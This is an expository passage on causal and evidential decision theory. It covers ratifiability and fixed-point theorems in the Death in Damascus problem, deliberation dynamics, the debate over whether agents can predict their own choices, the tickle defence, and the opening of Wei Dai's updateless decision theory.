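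Kakutani's theorem is about a rule f that assigns to each point x in a set a collection f(x) of points in the same set. Here the points are policies, and f(x) contains all the best replies to x. We need a collection because there can be ties. At p = 0.45, for example, every policy is a best reply. The theorem guarantees that some x belongs to its own f(x), and is therefore ratifiable, if four requirements hold:

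1. The set of policies is non-empty, convex and compact. "Convex" means that any mix of two policies is also a policy. "Compact" means that the set is bounded and includes its edges, so a sequence of policies cannot approach a limit that is not itself a policy. The two pure policies on their own are not a convex set, which is why the best-reply rule can simply swap them.
2. Every policy has at least one best reply. This follows because the payoff changes continuously with the policy followed, and a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum.
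3. Any mix of best replies is a best reply. This holds when a mix is worth the average of the policies it mixes.
4. The rule has a closed graph: if a sequence of policies approaches p, and their best replies approach q, then q is a best reply to p. This holds when the payoff also changes continuously with the policy that others have foreseen.

The Damascus problem shows why the third requirement matters. If we plot the best reply against the foreseen policy, the line runs along the top of the graph (certainly Aleppo) until p = 0.45, drops vertically to the bottom (certainly Damascus), and continues along the bottom. The vertical part consists of mixes of the two replies, which are equally good at p = 0.45. The diagonal, where the policy followed equals the policy foreseen, crosses this vertical part. Without the mixes, the diagonal would pass through a gap and there would be no fixed point.

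### Death as an opponent

The same theorem can be used to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, uses this connection to defend CDT. He treats the Damascus problem as a zero-sum game, where Death gains whatever the man loses. Such games often have no equilibrium in pure strategies, but game theorists do not think this discredits equilibrium. Harper argues that the lack of a ratifiable pure act should not discredit ratifiability either. He recommends choosing whichever ratifiable option has the highest causal expected utility by the agent's current beliefs.

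However, the ratifiable policy depends on how Death responds, so it can differ from the equilibrium strategy. If Death copies the man's probabilities, the man should go to Aleppo 45% of the time. Suppose instead that Death makes a best reply, going wherever the man is more likely to be. In equilibrium, the man then chooses each city half the time, which makes Death indifferent between them, and Death waits in Aleppo 45% of the time, which makes the man indifferent too. The man's expected payoff is 45 in both cases.

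Harper seems to overlook this difference. In his version, staying is worth a little extra because the man can visit his mother, and Harper claims deliberation would still end with even probabilities. An even mix is the man's equilibrium strategy in the game. But if Death copies the man's probabilities, the fixed point with Harper's numbers is a 52.5% chance of staying.

The method also works when the other party is a friend. In an example by the philosopher Reed Richter, two partners each choose between two options, and each expects the other to make the same choice. Each gets 10 if both take the first option, gets 100 if they choose differently, and loses 1,000 if both take the second. Richter thought it obvious that they should take the first. But an agent who expects its partner to take the first would get 100 by taking the second, so the first option is not ratifiable. Harper recommends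 taking the first with probability 0.9244, which has an expected payoff of 16.8.

This assumes that the partner copies the probabilities and then tosses a separate coin. If the two coins always landed the same way, the partners would both take the second option about 7.6% of the time, and the mix would average about −66. Harper makes the same assumption about Death, who can predict the man's mixed strategy but not the result of the toss.

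### When randomising does not help

Halpern's first condition is that randomising is free. In every state of the world, a mix of acts must produce the same mix of their outcomes, with nothing added or taken away. The second is that the evidence a mix provides is the corresponding mix of evidence:

P(s | a with probability α, otherwise b) = α × P(s | a) + (1 − α) × P(s | b).

A fee for tossing a coin violates the first condition. If the man has to pay 1 to randomise, at p = 0.45 each city is still worth 45 but the mix is worth only 44. He would do better to go straight to either city, but neither is ratifiable once he has settled on it. However small the fee, a mix of two best replies is no longer a best reply, so Kakutani's third requirement fails.

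Harper calls cases without a ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and accepts that CDT recommends nothing in them. Halpern replies that a penalty for randomising is not pathological, because randomising takes mental effort. With Rafael Pass, he showed that rock-paper-scissors has no Nash equilibrium if randomising reduces a player's payoff by any amount. He also notes that champions of the game clearly do not play the three moves at random with equal probability.

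Free randomising also fails if Death foresees how the coin will land. If the man uses the 45% coin, he dies wherever it sends him, and his average payoff is −4.5 because going to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 10. Before the toss, though, he still thinks there is a 45% chance that Death is in Aleppo. Holding Death's location fixed, he would expect 45 from ignoring the coin and going to either city. No policy, pure or mixed, is ratifiable, because a policy that goes to Aleppo with probability p has an average payoff of −10p, while the better of the two cities always has an expected payoff of at least 45 when Death's location is held fixed.

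Halpern illustrates a failure of the second condition with a red box and a blue box. An extremely accurate predictor puts $1,000 in the box that the agent will not choose. If the agent may randomise and both conditions hold, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each box half the time. Now suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees any randomising. An agent that randomises would do better to take the red box outright, but whichever box it takes outright, the money is in the other one, so no policy is ratifiable.

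Here the closed-graph requirement fails. Taking the red box is the best reply to a 99% or 99.9% chance of taking it, but at 100% the best reply jumps to the blue box. The proof needs the second condition only to rule out jumps like this one, so a weaker condition would be enough. If Death waited in Aleppo with probability p², for instance, the evidence from a mix would not be a mix of the evidence from its parts, but Death's response would still change smoothly with p. The man would then have a ratifiable policy at p² = 0.45, or about a 67% chance of going to Aleppo.

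Arntzenius (2008) argues in *No Regrets* that we can ignore predictors whose responses jump, since the laws of physics are plausibly continuous and no system governed by such laws could respond that way. That argument may rule out the predictor with the red and blue boxes, but it does not rule out a Death who foresees how the coin will land, because his chance of waiting in Aleppo changes smoothly as the man adjusts the coin's weighting.

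### Deliberation as a step-by-step search

Kakutani's theorem gives no instructions for finding the fixed point. Skyrms described a procedure by which an agent might reach one while making up its mind:

1. Estimate the probability that you will choose each option.
2. Work out what those probabilities imply about the state of the world, and compute each option's expected utility.
3. Take the average of these expected utilities, weighted by the choice probabilities. If an option is better than the average, call the difference its gain. Otherwise its gain is zero.
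4. Shift probability towards the options with positive gains, and start again.

An online simulator, wo's *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), uses the following rule for the last step:

new probability = (k × old probability + gain) / (k + sum of all gains).

A higher constant k makes the agent more cautious, so each shift is smaller. Suppose k is 100 and the man in Damascus begins with a 60% chance of going to Aleppo. Aleppo is then worth 30, Damascus 60, and the average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42. Damascus has a gain of 18 and Aleppo has none, so the new probability of Aleppo is 60/118, or about 0.51.

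| Step | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Average | Gain of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 0.508 | 39.2 | 50.8 | 44.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 45.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 44.1 | 45.9 | 45.1 | 0.9 |

The probability continues towards 0.45, where neither city has a gain. Under this rule, the agent stops moving only when no option is better than the average. Every option it might choose is then equally good and no other option is better, so its policy is ratifiable. The rule is also continuous and gives a single answer for each input, so Arntzenius can use L. E. J. Brouwer's simpler fixed-point theorem, which covers continuous functions from such a set to itself, to prove that an equilibrium exists.

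Other rules can reach the same result. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives one that multiplies each option's probability by the ratio of its expected utility to the average, with the worst outcome's utility set to zero. Starting from 0.6, it reaches 0.46 in one step and 0.451 in two. But the rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so a man who starts out certain that he will go to Aleppo stays certain, even though going to Aleppo is not ratifiable.

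A rule can also fail to reach a fixed point that exists. If k is 10 instead of 100, the man overreacts at every step, and his probability of going to Aleppo moves from 0.6 to 0.21, then 0.83, then 0.11. Halpern claims in a footnote that his argument also shows that Skyrms's process converges, but the argument shows only that a fixed point exists. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes more carefully that continuous deliberation of this kind is sure to converge in the Damascus problem, but that deliberation in separate steps may oscillate unless the agent's adjustments shrink over time. He adds that with more than two options, a stable equilibrium is not guaranteed.

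The procedure also requires the agent to read its own inclinations at every step, accurately enough to put a number on each option, and to know how Death's location depends on those numbers. Whether an agent can coherently predict its own choice in this way is disputed. By contrast, solving the equation 90 − 100p = 100p requires only the payoffs and a description of how Death responds, so someone who has never observed the man could do it.

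### More than one fixed point

When several policies are ratifiable, the agent's starting point can determine which one it reaches. In Skyrms's Nice Demon problem, the first act yields 1 and the second yields 2 if the demon predicted it correctly, and either yields nothing if the prediction is wrong. Let p be the agent's probability of doing the first act, and suppose the demon predicts that act with the same probability. The first act is then worth p and the second 2(1 − p), so they are equal at p = 2/3.

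An agent that starts with a probability above 2/3 of doing the first act finds that act better and becomes increasingly sure that it will do it. An agent that starts below 2/3 moves towards the second act. Both acts are ratifiable, and so is the mix that gives the first act a probability of 2/3, although any small change in that probability leads the agent away from the mix. An agent that starts at 0.7 ends up choosing the first act and one that starts at 0.6 ends up choosing the second, though both have followed the procedure correctly.

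Harper describes a more lopsided case, also from Skyrms, with three shells. If a very good predictor foresaw the agent taking the first shell, he put ten cents under it and nothing under the others. If he foresaw the second, he put $10 under it and $100 under the third. If he foresaw the third, he put $20 under it and $200 under the second. The first shell is the only ratifiable pure choice, but taking the second shell with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and is worth about $73. According to Harper, deliberation leads to this mix unless the agent begins more than 99.86% sure that the predictor foresaw the first shell, in which case the agent ends up with the ten cents.

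### What to do at equilibrium

Harper thinks that the agent should carry out the mixed strategy, and that an agent stuck at the fixed point can act as its own chance device. Arntzenius tentatively holds instead that making a mixed decision is just having certain probabilities for one's acts at the end of deliberation. He observes that we rarely have a suitable chance device in our heads, and that if we did, setting its dial would be a new decision with infinitely many options. He admits it is odd that, on his view, decision theory would evaluate the agent's beliefs about what it will do and would no longer determine which act it should perform.

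He applies the view to Egan's button. Suppose pressing it is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −100 if it is, not pressing is worth 0, and the probability of being a psychopath is 0.9 if the agent presses and 0 if it does not. The agent is in equilibrium when it thinks there is about a 10% chance that it will press. (Arntzenius's own figure is 10/110, or 9.1%, but at that point pressing is still slightly better. The exact figure is 10/99.)

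Arntzenius regards the step-by-step process as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. He thinks an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has higher expected utility than the one it is in. In the Nice Demon problem, such an agent would choose the second act, regardless of where a less ideal agent's deliberation might have started.

Joyce thinks that CDT already requires the agent to reach equilibrium. He compares an agent that acts on its first calculation to a blackjack player who decides whether to take another card without looking at her face-down card, when looking costs nothing. When the agent finds that one option currently seems better, it learns something about what it will probably do, and so about the state of the world. Joyce requires the agent to use all such free information before it acts, and at equilibrium none is left.

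According to Joyce, once deliberation reaches a tie, the agent may choose any of the tied options. In a version of the shooting case where the agent gains 10 by hitting the target and loses 30 by missing, deliberation ends when the agent thinks it has a 25% chance of having the lesion. It may then shoot, refrain or toss a coin of any bias. It will regret shooting as soon as it has irrevocably decided to, because the decision will make the lesion seem more likely, but it cannot yet know whether that regret will be justified. There is a 25% chance that it would lose 30 by shooting and a 75% chance that it would forgo 10 by refraining, so the expected losses are equal.

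For Joyce, this makes it irrelevant whether the mixed policy is ratifiable, because the pure acts have the same expected utility at equilibrium. It also limits what the agent can know about itself. If the man in Damascus knew that he always broke ties by staying, his probability of going to Aleppo would be 0 and the two acts would no longer be tied. If Death knew of this habit, the man would end up with nothing. Joyce could reply that the man cannot influence what Death has already foreseen, but "pick either" is much safer advice for someone whose picks are unpredictable.

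Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also tentatively prefers Joyce's approach. He argues that defences of CDT that appeal to mixed decisions often rely on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. Armendt thinks neither Joyce's requirement nor Arntzenius's is needed. In his view, CDT gives correct advice for the agent's beliefs at each moment, so a man who has to act while he is 60% sure of going to Aleppo should stay in Damascus. Deliberation takes time, and it can be rational to stop before reaching equilibrium. An agent that foresees how deliberation will go in such a problem can skip it and just pick an option.

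### Predictors that foresee how indecision ends

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz argues against the assumption that being undecided is worth the average of the options. He considers a symmetrical Damascus problem in which death is worth −10 and survival 0. On Skyrms's model, for a man who is evenly undecided, indecision is worth −5. But if Death can foresee how the indecision will end, the man is sure to die, so indecision is worth −10. Choosing either city outright, with Death's location held fixed, would give him an even chance of survival. Being undecided is therefore unstable, and so is deciding on either city.

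He then supposes that Death always foresees how indecision ends, but foresees straightforward decisions only 60% of the time. A man who decides on a city has a 40% chance of survival, while one who stays undecided has none. It seems clear that the man should decide, though neither decision is ratifiable.

One response, following Arntzenius, is to treat indecision as just a set of probabilities over the agent's options. Schwarz replies that he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, which would have to cover what the agent does as well as what it believes it will do. He adds that a predictor could penalise the beliefs themselves. If Death's sister will kill anyone who ends deliberation unsure, the man should surely choose a city.

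Dmitri, a commenter on the post who is evidently Gallow, objects that the problem does have an equilibrium. If indecision is listed as a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is, the unique equilibrium gives it probability 0 and each city probability 1/2. But having those probabilities seems to be the same as being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Dmitri concludes that someone who accepts deliberational CDT should deny that indecision is an option. Schwarz agrees that it is not a further option, but insists that a theory that offers indecision as the solution must count the penalties that come with it.

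Schwarz's answer seems right for anyone who wants a policy to carry out. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that there is a consistent set of beliefs for the man to hold about where he and Death will be, but if he acts on them, he still gets killed every time. The guarantee holds for a theorist who, like Arntzenius, evaluates only the beliefs, but such a theorist does not say what the man should do.

Schwarz is unsure what to put in place of equilibrium. Perhaps every choice in such a problem is irrational, or decision theory is silent about it, or there is no fact about which choices are permitted. Another of his suggestions is to evaluate groups of options. He adds a third city, Homs, where the man will certainly be tortured, and replaces Death with the god Dionysos, who can also foresee how indecision ends:

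| | Foreseen: Aleppo | Foreseen: Damascus | Foreseen: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only city that is ratifiable, but it is a terrible choice. The option "Aleppo or Damascus", valued at the average of the two, is also ratifiable and much better. The man could first choose that pair and then go to either city, since neither is a stable choice within the pair.

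Dmitri would also avoid Homs here, but for a different reason. Given what Dionysos has then foreseen, going to Aleppo or Damascus makes things 9 better than going to Homs, while going to Homs makes things only 5 better than the alternatives. If the two entries of −25 were −30, that 5 would become 10, and Dmitri would go to Homs. Under the grouping rule, the man would still go to Aleppo or Damascus, where he could expect to lose 1 rather than 20.

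## Whether an agent can, or must, predict its own choice

Skyrms's step-by-step method asks an agent to put a number on its own inclinations. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether anyone can do that while still making up their mind. The argument involves three claims that are easy to run together:

1. An agent can have probabilities for the acts it is choosing among.
2. It needs those probabilities to choose rationally.
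3. It must observe its own decision before it acts.

A diner may have a hunch about what she will order without needing that hunch in order to choose, and she can use it without having watched herself decide. The definition of ratifiability relies on none of the three claims. It compares acts on the supposition that the agent will do A, and an agent can have beliefs on that supposition without any opinion about how likely she is to do A. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, made this point in 1929. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes his remark that we can have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p".

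### Betting on one's own acts

Isaac Levi coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. He and Wolfgang Spohn both hold that an agent should have no probabilities for the acts it is choosing among, and they argue for this by considering bets. On a common view, an agent's probability for an event is the price it considers fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. For example, someone equally willing to buy or sell a rain ticket for 45 cents thinks rain is 45% likely.

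Spohn argued in 1977 that tickets on one's own acts do not work this way. Rabinowicz reconstructs his reasoning in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Suppose doing A is worth 6 to the agent and B is worth 10. A ticket on A that costs 10 and pays 15 would raise the value of A to 11, so the agent should buy it and do A. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 would raise A only to 8, so the agent should decline it and do B. Both tickets cost two-thirds of their prize, so any fixed degree of belief in A would make both worth buying or neither. The agent's willingness to bet therefore depends on how much it stands to gain and does not measure what it expects to do.

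In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) restates his earlier argument, which goes further. The same agent is offered a ticket that costs 99 and pays 100 if it does B. Buying the ticket and doing B is worth 11, more than any other combination, and the agent should buy the ticket at any price up to 100. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is therefore certain that it will do B. But Levi holds that an act the agent is certain it won't do is not one of its options, so A was never available and the advice to prefer B was empty. Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to their own options, because otherwise decision theory would give only empty advice.

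Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to buy the ticket and do B together, but not to buy the ticket by itself. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow car may want to swerve and accelerate, but will not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls the whole combination, so such doubts do not arise. An agent that considers the ticket by itself is treating B as something that will happen to it, and is no longer deliberating about B.

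Levi's answer is fair for the situation he describes, but a tie between the options is a problem for his method. Suppose A and B are both worth 10. An agent offered a ticket on A for 99 should buy it and do A. If offered a ticket on B instead, it should buy that and do B. The method therefore makes the agent at least 99% sure of each of two mutually exclusive acts. Levi replies that no rational agent would pay full price for both tickets. That is true if the agent has to hold both, but in this method it is offered only one at a time. The prices show what the agent would do if someone paid it, which may differ considerably from what it expected to do before the offer.

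Rabinowicz accepts that agents have no betting rates for their present options, because offering an agent a bet on an act changes how likely the agent is to perform it. He concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, likewise attributes the problem to a flawed model of how to measure belief.

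Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change the agent's motives. The agent promises to either buy or sell a ticket on A at a set price, whichever the other party picks, without knowing which it will be. If the agent thinks A is 30% likely and the ticket pays 100, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero at a price of 30. At any other price, one of them has a negative expected value. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value will therefore make the promise only at 30. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what others will ask of them, and that under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty, the agent would refuse even at 30.

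Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. They compare Ramsey's model of belief to a bank of switches, each of which accepts or declines a gamble. The settings show the agent's beliefs about everything except the settings themselves, since a gamble on a setting is just a reward for choosing it. But the model is easy to extend, for instance by adding a digital assistant that forecasts the agent's acts. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Ramsey does not, so they can disagree about whether the agent has a "probability" for its act without disagreeing about the agent itself.

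### Whether self-prediction has any use

Levi's position is milder than his slogan suggests, because he grants that an agent can coherently have probabilities for its options. He calls these probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" because the agent should not use them to calculate expected values. Spohn had similarly argued that people choose the act they like most, regardless of how probable it is.

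Rabinowicz gives three replies. First, an agent that had good evidence yesterday about today's choice does not lose that evidence when it starts to deliberate. Second, a low probability of choosing an unattractive option can be a reason not to spend time on it. Third, the man in Damascus wavers *because* his self-prediction keeps changing. Spohn answers that the last two replies belong to a theory of how deliberation unfolds, and that decision theory is not such a theory.

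Whether an agent needs these probabilities depends on the theory and the problem. EDT can do without them, and so can CDT in Newcomb's problem. Joyce says that nothing in CDT forces agents to predict their own acts, and it is true that the theory never multiplies a utility by the probability of an act. In Damascus, however, a belief about Death implies a belief about oneself. If Death is 99% accurate and the man thinks there is a 45% chance that Death is in Aleppo, then his probability x of going there must satisfy

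0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.45,

which makes x about 0.449. A man with no probability for his own act can have none for Death's location either, so CDT gives him no advice.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to be the probability of each choice given each forecast. To get the probability of each forecast given each choice, the agent also needs probabilities for the forecasts, and these imply probabilities for its own acts. His worry has some basis, because if both kinds of conditional probability are 99% for both acts, the agent must consider itself exactly 50% likely to one-box. But we can state the problem using only the probability of each forecast given each act, which doesn't imply how likely the agent is to one-box. EDT needs only these probabilities to value one-boxing at $990,000.

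Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rebuts many of the arguments against self-prediction and suggests several uses for it. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, replies that he overlooks the most plausible version of the view he opposes. A good candidate for that version is a principle Joyce accepts, that an agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do while it is deliberating. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, explains that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts. By making up its mind, the agent creates evidence that outweighs its track record.

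Liu and Price (2018) compare this to being asked whether you believe it is raining. You answer by thinking about the weather, not by examining your own mind. In the same way, an agent asked what it will do thinks about what to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the contrast between predicting and deciding with a volunteer who lets neuroscientists control her thoughts through a chip in her brain. When they tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, she predicts that she will go but has not decided to. A decision also gives someone a view of their future, but it is based on reasons for acting rather than evidence about what is likely.

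If this is right, agents can know what they are about to do, but usually because they have decided. In any case, it would be too strong to require every agent to foresee its final act. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers an agent inclined to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. An ordinary agent can also have a reason to do the opposite of what it predicts. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, 2018) gives an example in which someone pays the agent $100 minus $1 for each percentage point of prior confidence it had in the act it performs. An agent that is 90% sure of A gets $10 for A and $90 for B, so it should do B, but it would have the same problem if it were sure of B. It can still know that it will choose by tossing a fair coin, a ratifiable policy that pays $50.

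### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The best-known mathematical framework for decisions already leaves out self-prediction. In Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an act is a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to each state s of the world. The agent ranks all such functions. If its ranking obeys certain axioms, there are probabilities P and utilities u such that it prefers f to g exactly when

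Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) × u(g(s)).

In Savage's framework, only states and sets of states have probabilities. "I choose f" is neither, so the agent has no beliefs about its own choice.

Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in the 1960s. In their framework, acts, states and consequences are all propositions of the same kind, and the agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Each has a probability and a desirability. If A and B exclude each other, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities weighted by their probabilities:

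U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose that staying has desirability 10, fleeing has desirability 0, and "I stay or I flee" has desirability 6. If these are the man's only options, he must think he is 60% likely to stay. The framework therefore connects act probabilities to preferences without using bets, although Levi could reply that nobody gets to choose "I stay or I flee" itself.

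In 2025, defenders of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework argued from the premise that an agent is part of the world it reasons about. They held that a model of such an agent should include every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself, and leave out whatever the agent thinks is impossible. Savage's framework does neither, because it has no propositions about the agent's present acts and requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't.

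Levi defends Savage by pointing out that the division into acts and states is meant to settle which propositions have probabilities in a particular problem, not to describe two kinds of thing. An act in one problem can be a state in another. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it is less satisfactory for someone facing a twin or a predictor, who may want to treat the same choice as both an option and evidence within a single problem.

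Adopting the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not commit anyone to EDT, because a causal theorist can use the same propositions and change what the agent supposes when it evaluates an act. A belief about an act also does not represent that act as under the agent's control. One drawback of the framework is that it leaves out propositions the agent considers impossible, so a man who is certain that he will stay can no longer evaluate "I flee".

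### The tickle defence

Once an agent can have beliefs about itself, EDT's recommendations depend on how much the agent knows about itself. Ellery Eells used this in the 1980s to argue that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT. In one variant of the chewing-gum case, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Eells argues that the gene can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows these already has whatever evidence about the gene the choice would provide.

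Suppose that half of all people crave cigarettes. Of those who do, 90% have the gene and 80% smoke. Of those who don't, 10% have the gene and 20% smoke. Within each group, people with and without the gene are equally likely to smoke. In the whole population, 74% of smokers have the gene, compared with 26% of abstainers. But an agent that notices its own craving has a 90% chance of having the gene whether or not it smokes, so it may as well smoke.

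Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the general argument. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, and C the common cause, here the gene. Eells assumes that

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

Independence is symmetric, so for an agent that knows T, the act A is no evidence about C. The name "tickle defence" comes from an imagined tickle in the little finger that the agent feels exactly when the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full. Real agents may feel no such tickle, but they can know T, which philosophers call a "metatickle". If the predictor based its forecast on T, an evidential agent that knows T should take both boxes.

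The defence fails if the predictor knows something relevant about the agent that the agent does not, or if the common cause affects how the agent reasons from its beliefs and desires to an act. Eells thought this influence on reasoning was too small to matter. He also had to explain how an agent comes to know T.

### Learning about oneself during deliberation

Simon Huttegger offers such an explanation. An evidential agent that deliberates by Skyrms's method in Newcomb's problem ends up undecided but more likely to one-box. Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, but Huttegger objects that being in a hurry is not part of an agent's preferences. In his own model, the agent shifts towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value while also learning about itself, which moves the probability of each state given one act closer to the probability of that state given the other.

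In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher evidential value only if

P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box) > 0.001.

With a 99% accurate predictor, the difference starts at 0.98. If deliberation eventually brings it to zero, it must first fall below 0.001, and from then on the agent moves towards two-boxing. Neither the speed of the two processes nor the final probability that the box is full affects this result. Huttegger concedes that deliberation will not bring the difference to zero if hidden factors affect the choice.

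Khan applies the model to Damascus, with survival worth 10 and the journey costing 1. Staying is then worth 10 × P(Aleppo | stay) and fleeing is worth 9 − 10 × P(Aleppo | flee), where "Aleppo" means that Death is there. Staying is better if

P(Aleppo | stay) + P(Aleppo | flee) > 0.9.

This condition depends on the sum of the two probabilities, so moving them closer together need not change which act is better. If Death is 99% accurate, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99. Khan suggests that they should meet at their average, 0.5. Their sum remains 1, and the man becomes certain that he will stay. If Death were only 79% accurate about people who flee, the sum would be 0.8 and the man would become certain that he will flee. If the probabilities meet at their average, deliberation always ends with the act that EDT favoured at the start.

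A causal deliberator facing a 99% accurate Death would instead settle on about a 44.9% chance of fleeing. (Khan gives 47.4%, but the two cities are not equally good at that probability.) An evidential deliberator would end up there only if its probabilities left the shortest path and arrived at exactly the right point, with the two processes running at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan calls this "forced". In problems with two acts and two states, the reconciliation of EDT with CDT therefore holds for Newcomb's structure but needs special assumptions to hold for the structure of Damascus.

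The averaging rule is also flawed because it leaves the man certain that he will stay, yet only 50% sure that Death is in Damascus. Once he is certain he will stay, he should be 99% sure that Death is there, because Death's predictions are 99% accurate.

### Knowing one's own mixed policy

Demski's argument that CDT and EDT agree keeps the agent's knowledge of itself connected to what others have foreseen. It applies to an agent that chooses a mixed policy, and it makes four assumptions:

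1. The agent knows which mixed policy p it is following.
2. It randomises faithfully. Only the policy influences the act, so once the agent knows p, the toss is no evidence about anything except its own effects.
3. The policy gives every act at least some small probability, because EDT cannot evaluate an act with probability zero.
4. Acts get more than this minimum only if they have the highest expected utility by the agent's theory.

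For a state s that the act does not influence, the second assumption gives P(s | a, p) = P(s | p). The evidential value of an act is therefore

Σ P(s | a, p) × u(a, s) = Σ P(s | p) × u(a, s) = V(a, p),

which is also its causal value. Both theories then allow exactly the same policies. These are the ratifiable ones, apart from the small probability that every act must have.

Suppose the minimum probability of each act is 1%, and a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. An agent that knows it one-boxes 99% of the time values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000, whichever decision theory it uses. It therefore has to lower its probability of one-boxing, and it can stop only at 1%, where the acts are worth $10,000 and $11,000. The figures match those in Jeffrey's example, where slips of the hand play the part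 of the 1% of random acts. The agent averages $10,990, but it would have averaged $990,010 if it had always been a 99% one-boxer. An evidential agent that knows its policy also defects against a psychological twin who tosses a separate coin, because the agent's own toss is no evidence about what the twin will do.

If an agent is nearly certain of its policy and its choices respond smoothly to its beliefs, the evidential and causal values of each act are nearly equal, so perfect self-knowledge is not essential.

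Demski considers faithful randomising the hardest assumption to accept. If a perfect predictor can foresee the toss, one-boxing is still strong evidence that the opaque box is full, even after the agent has learned its policy, so EDT still recommends it. Demski also describes a game of matching pennies against an opponent who sees the agent's move first. The agent always gets 0, but a causal agent that cannot tell what it will do expects 1/2 from either move. It will turn down a sure 1/4 to keep playing, while an evidential agent will accept it. Demski blames the causal agent's estimates, which experience keeps contradicting, and proposes that they should match the evidential ones. Here CDT would have to change to agree with EDT, whereas in Newcomb's problem self-knowledge changes what EDT recommends.

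The result also depends on Demski's agent taking its policy as known and comparing acts. If the agent compared policies before knowing which one it would follow, EDT and CDT would disagree again, because a policy of one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box even when the outcome of the toss is not. An evidential agent would then choose to one-box as often as it could. An agent that already knows its policy cannot compare policies this way, because it assigns every other policy probability zero.

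## Choosing the whole policy at once: updateless decision theory

In August 2009 Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed a decision theory in which an agent evaluates its choices by its prior beliefs, without first learning which policy it follows. His post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, drew on the forum's discussions of Yudkowsky's then unpublished timeless decision theory. Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In its first version, now called UDT1, the agent chose one output at a time and still relied on a forecast of its own behaviour. Dai removed that forecast in 2010 by having the agent choose its whole policy at once.

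### The first algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code and to an input X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data. S must choose an output Y, and the problem is how it should do so. Dai remarks that the answer isn't "Run S", because the question is what S should be. Every algorithm runs itself, whether it takes one box or both, so the instruction favours neither choice. Reading its own code to predict its output wouldn't help S either, because Dai is looking for a standard that makes one piece of code better than another, and a forecast doesn't provide one.

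Dai judges each possible output of S by what follows from S returning it instead of another. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S on X will receive Y and continue accordingly. The same output also affects a program that contains a different subroutine with the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent's action and the predictor's model of the agent both depend on what S returns for the input "two boxes", so a different output changes both the choice and the contents of the opaque box.

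UDT1 works as follows:

1. The designer gives S a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, any of which might describe the universe. An execution history is a record of everything that happens when a program runs. Let E be a list of histories, one for each program, and let the utility function U assign a value U(E) to each such list.
2. S receives an input X.
3. For each possible output Y, S assigns a probability to every E, on the supposition that it returns Y for X. Dai calls the subroutine that supplies these probabilities the "mathematical intuition", M.
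4. S multiplies each probability by U(E) and adds up the results.
5. S returns the output with the highest total.

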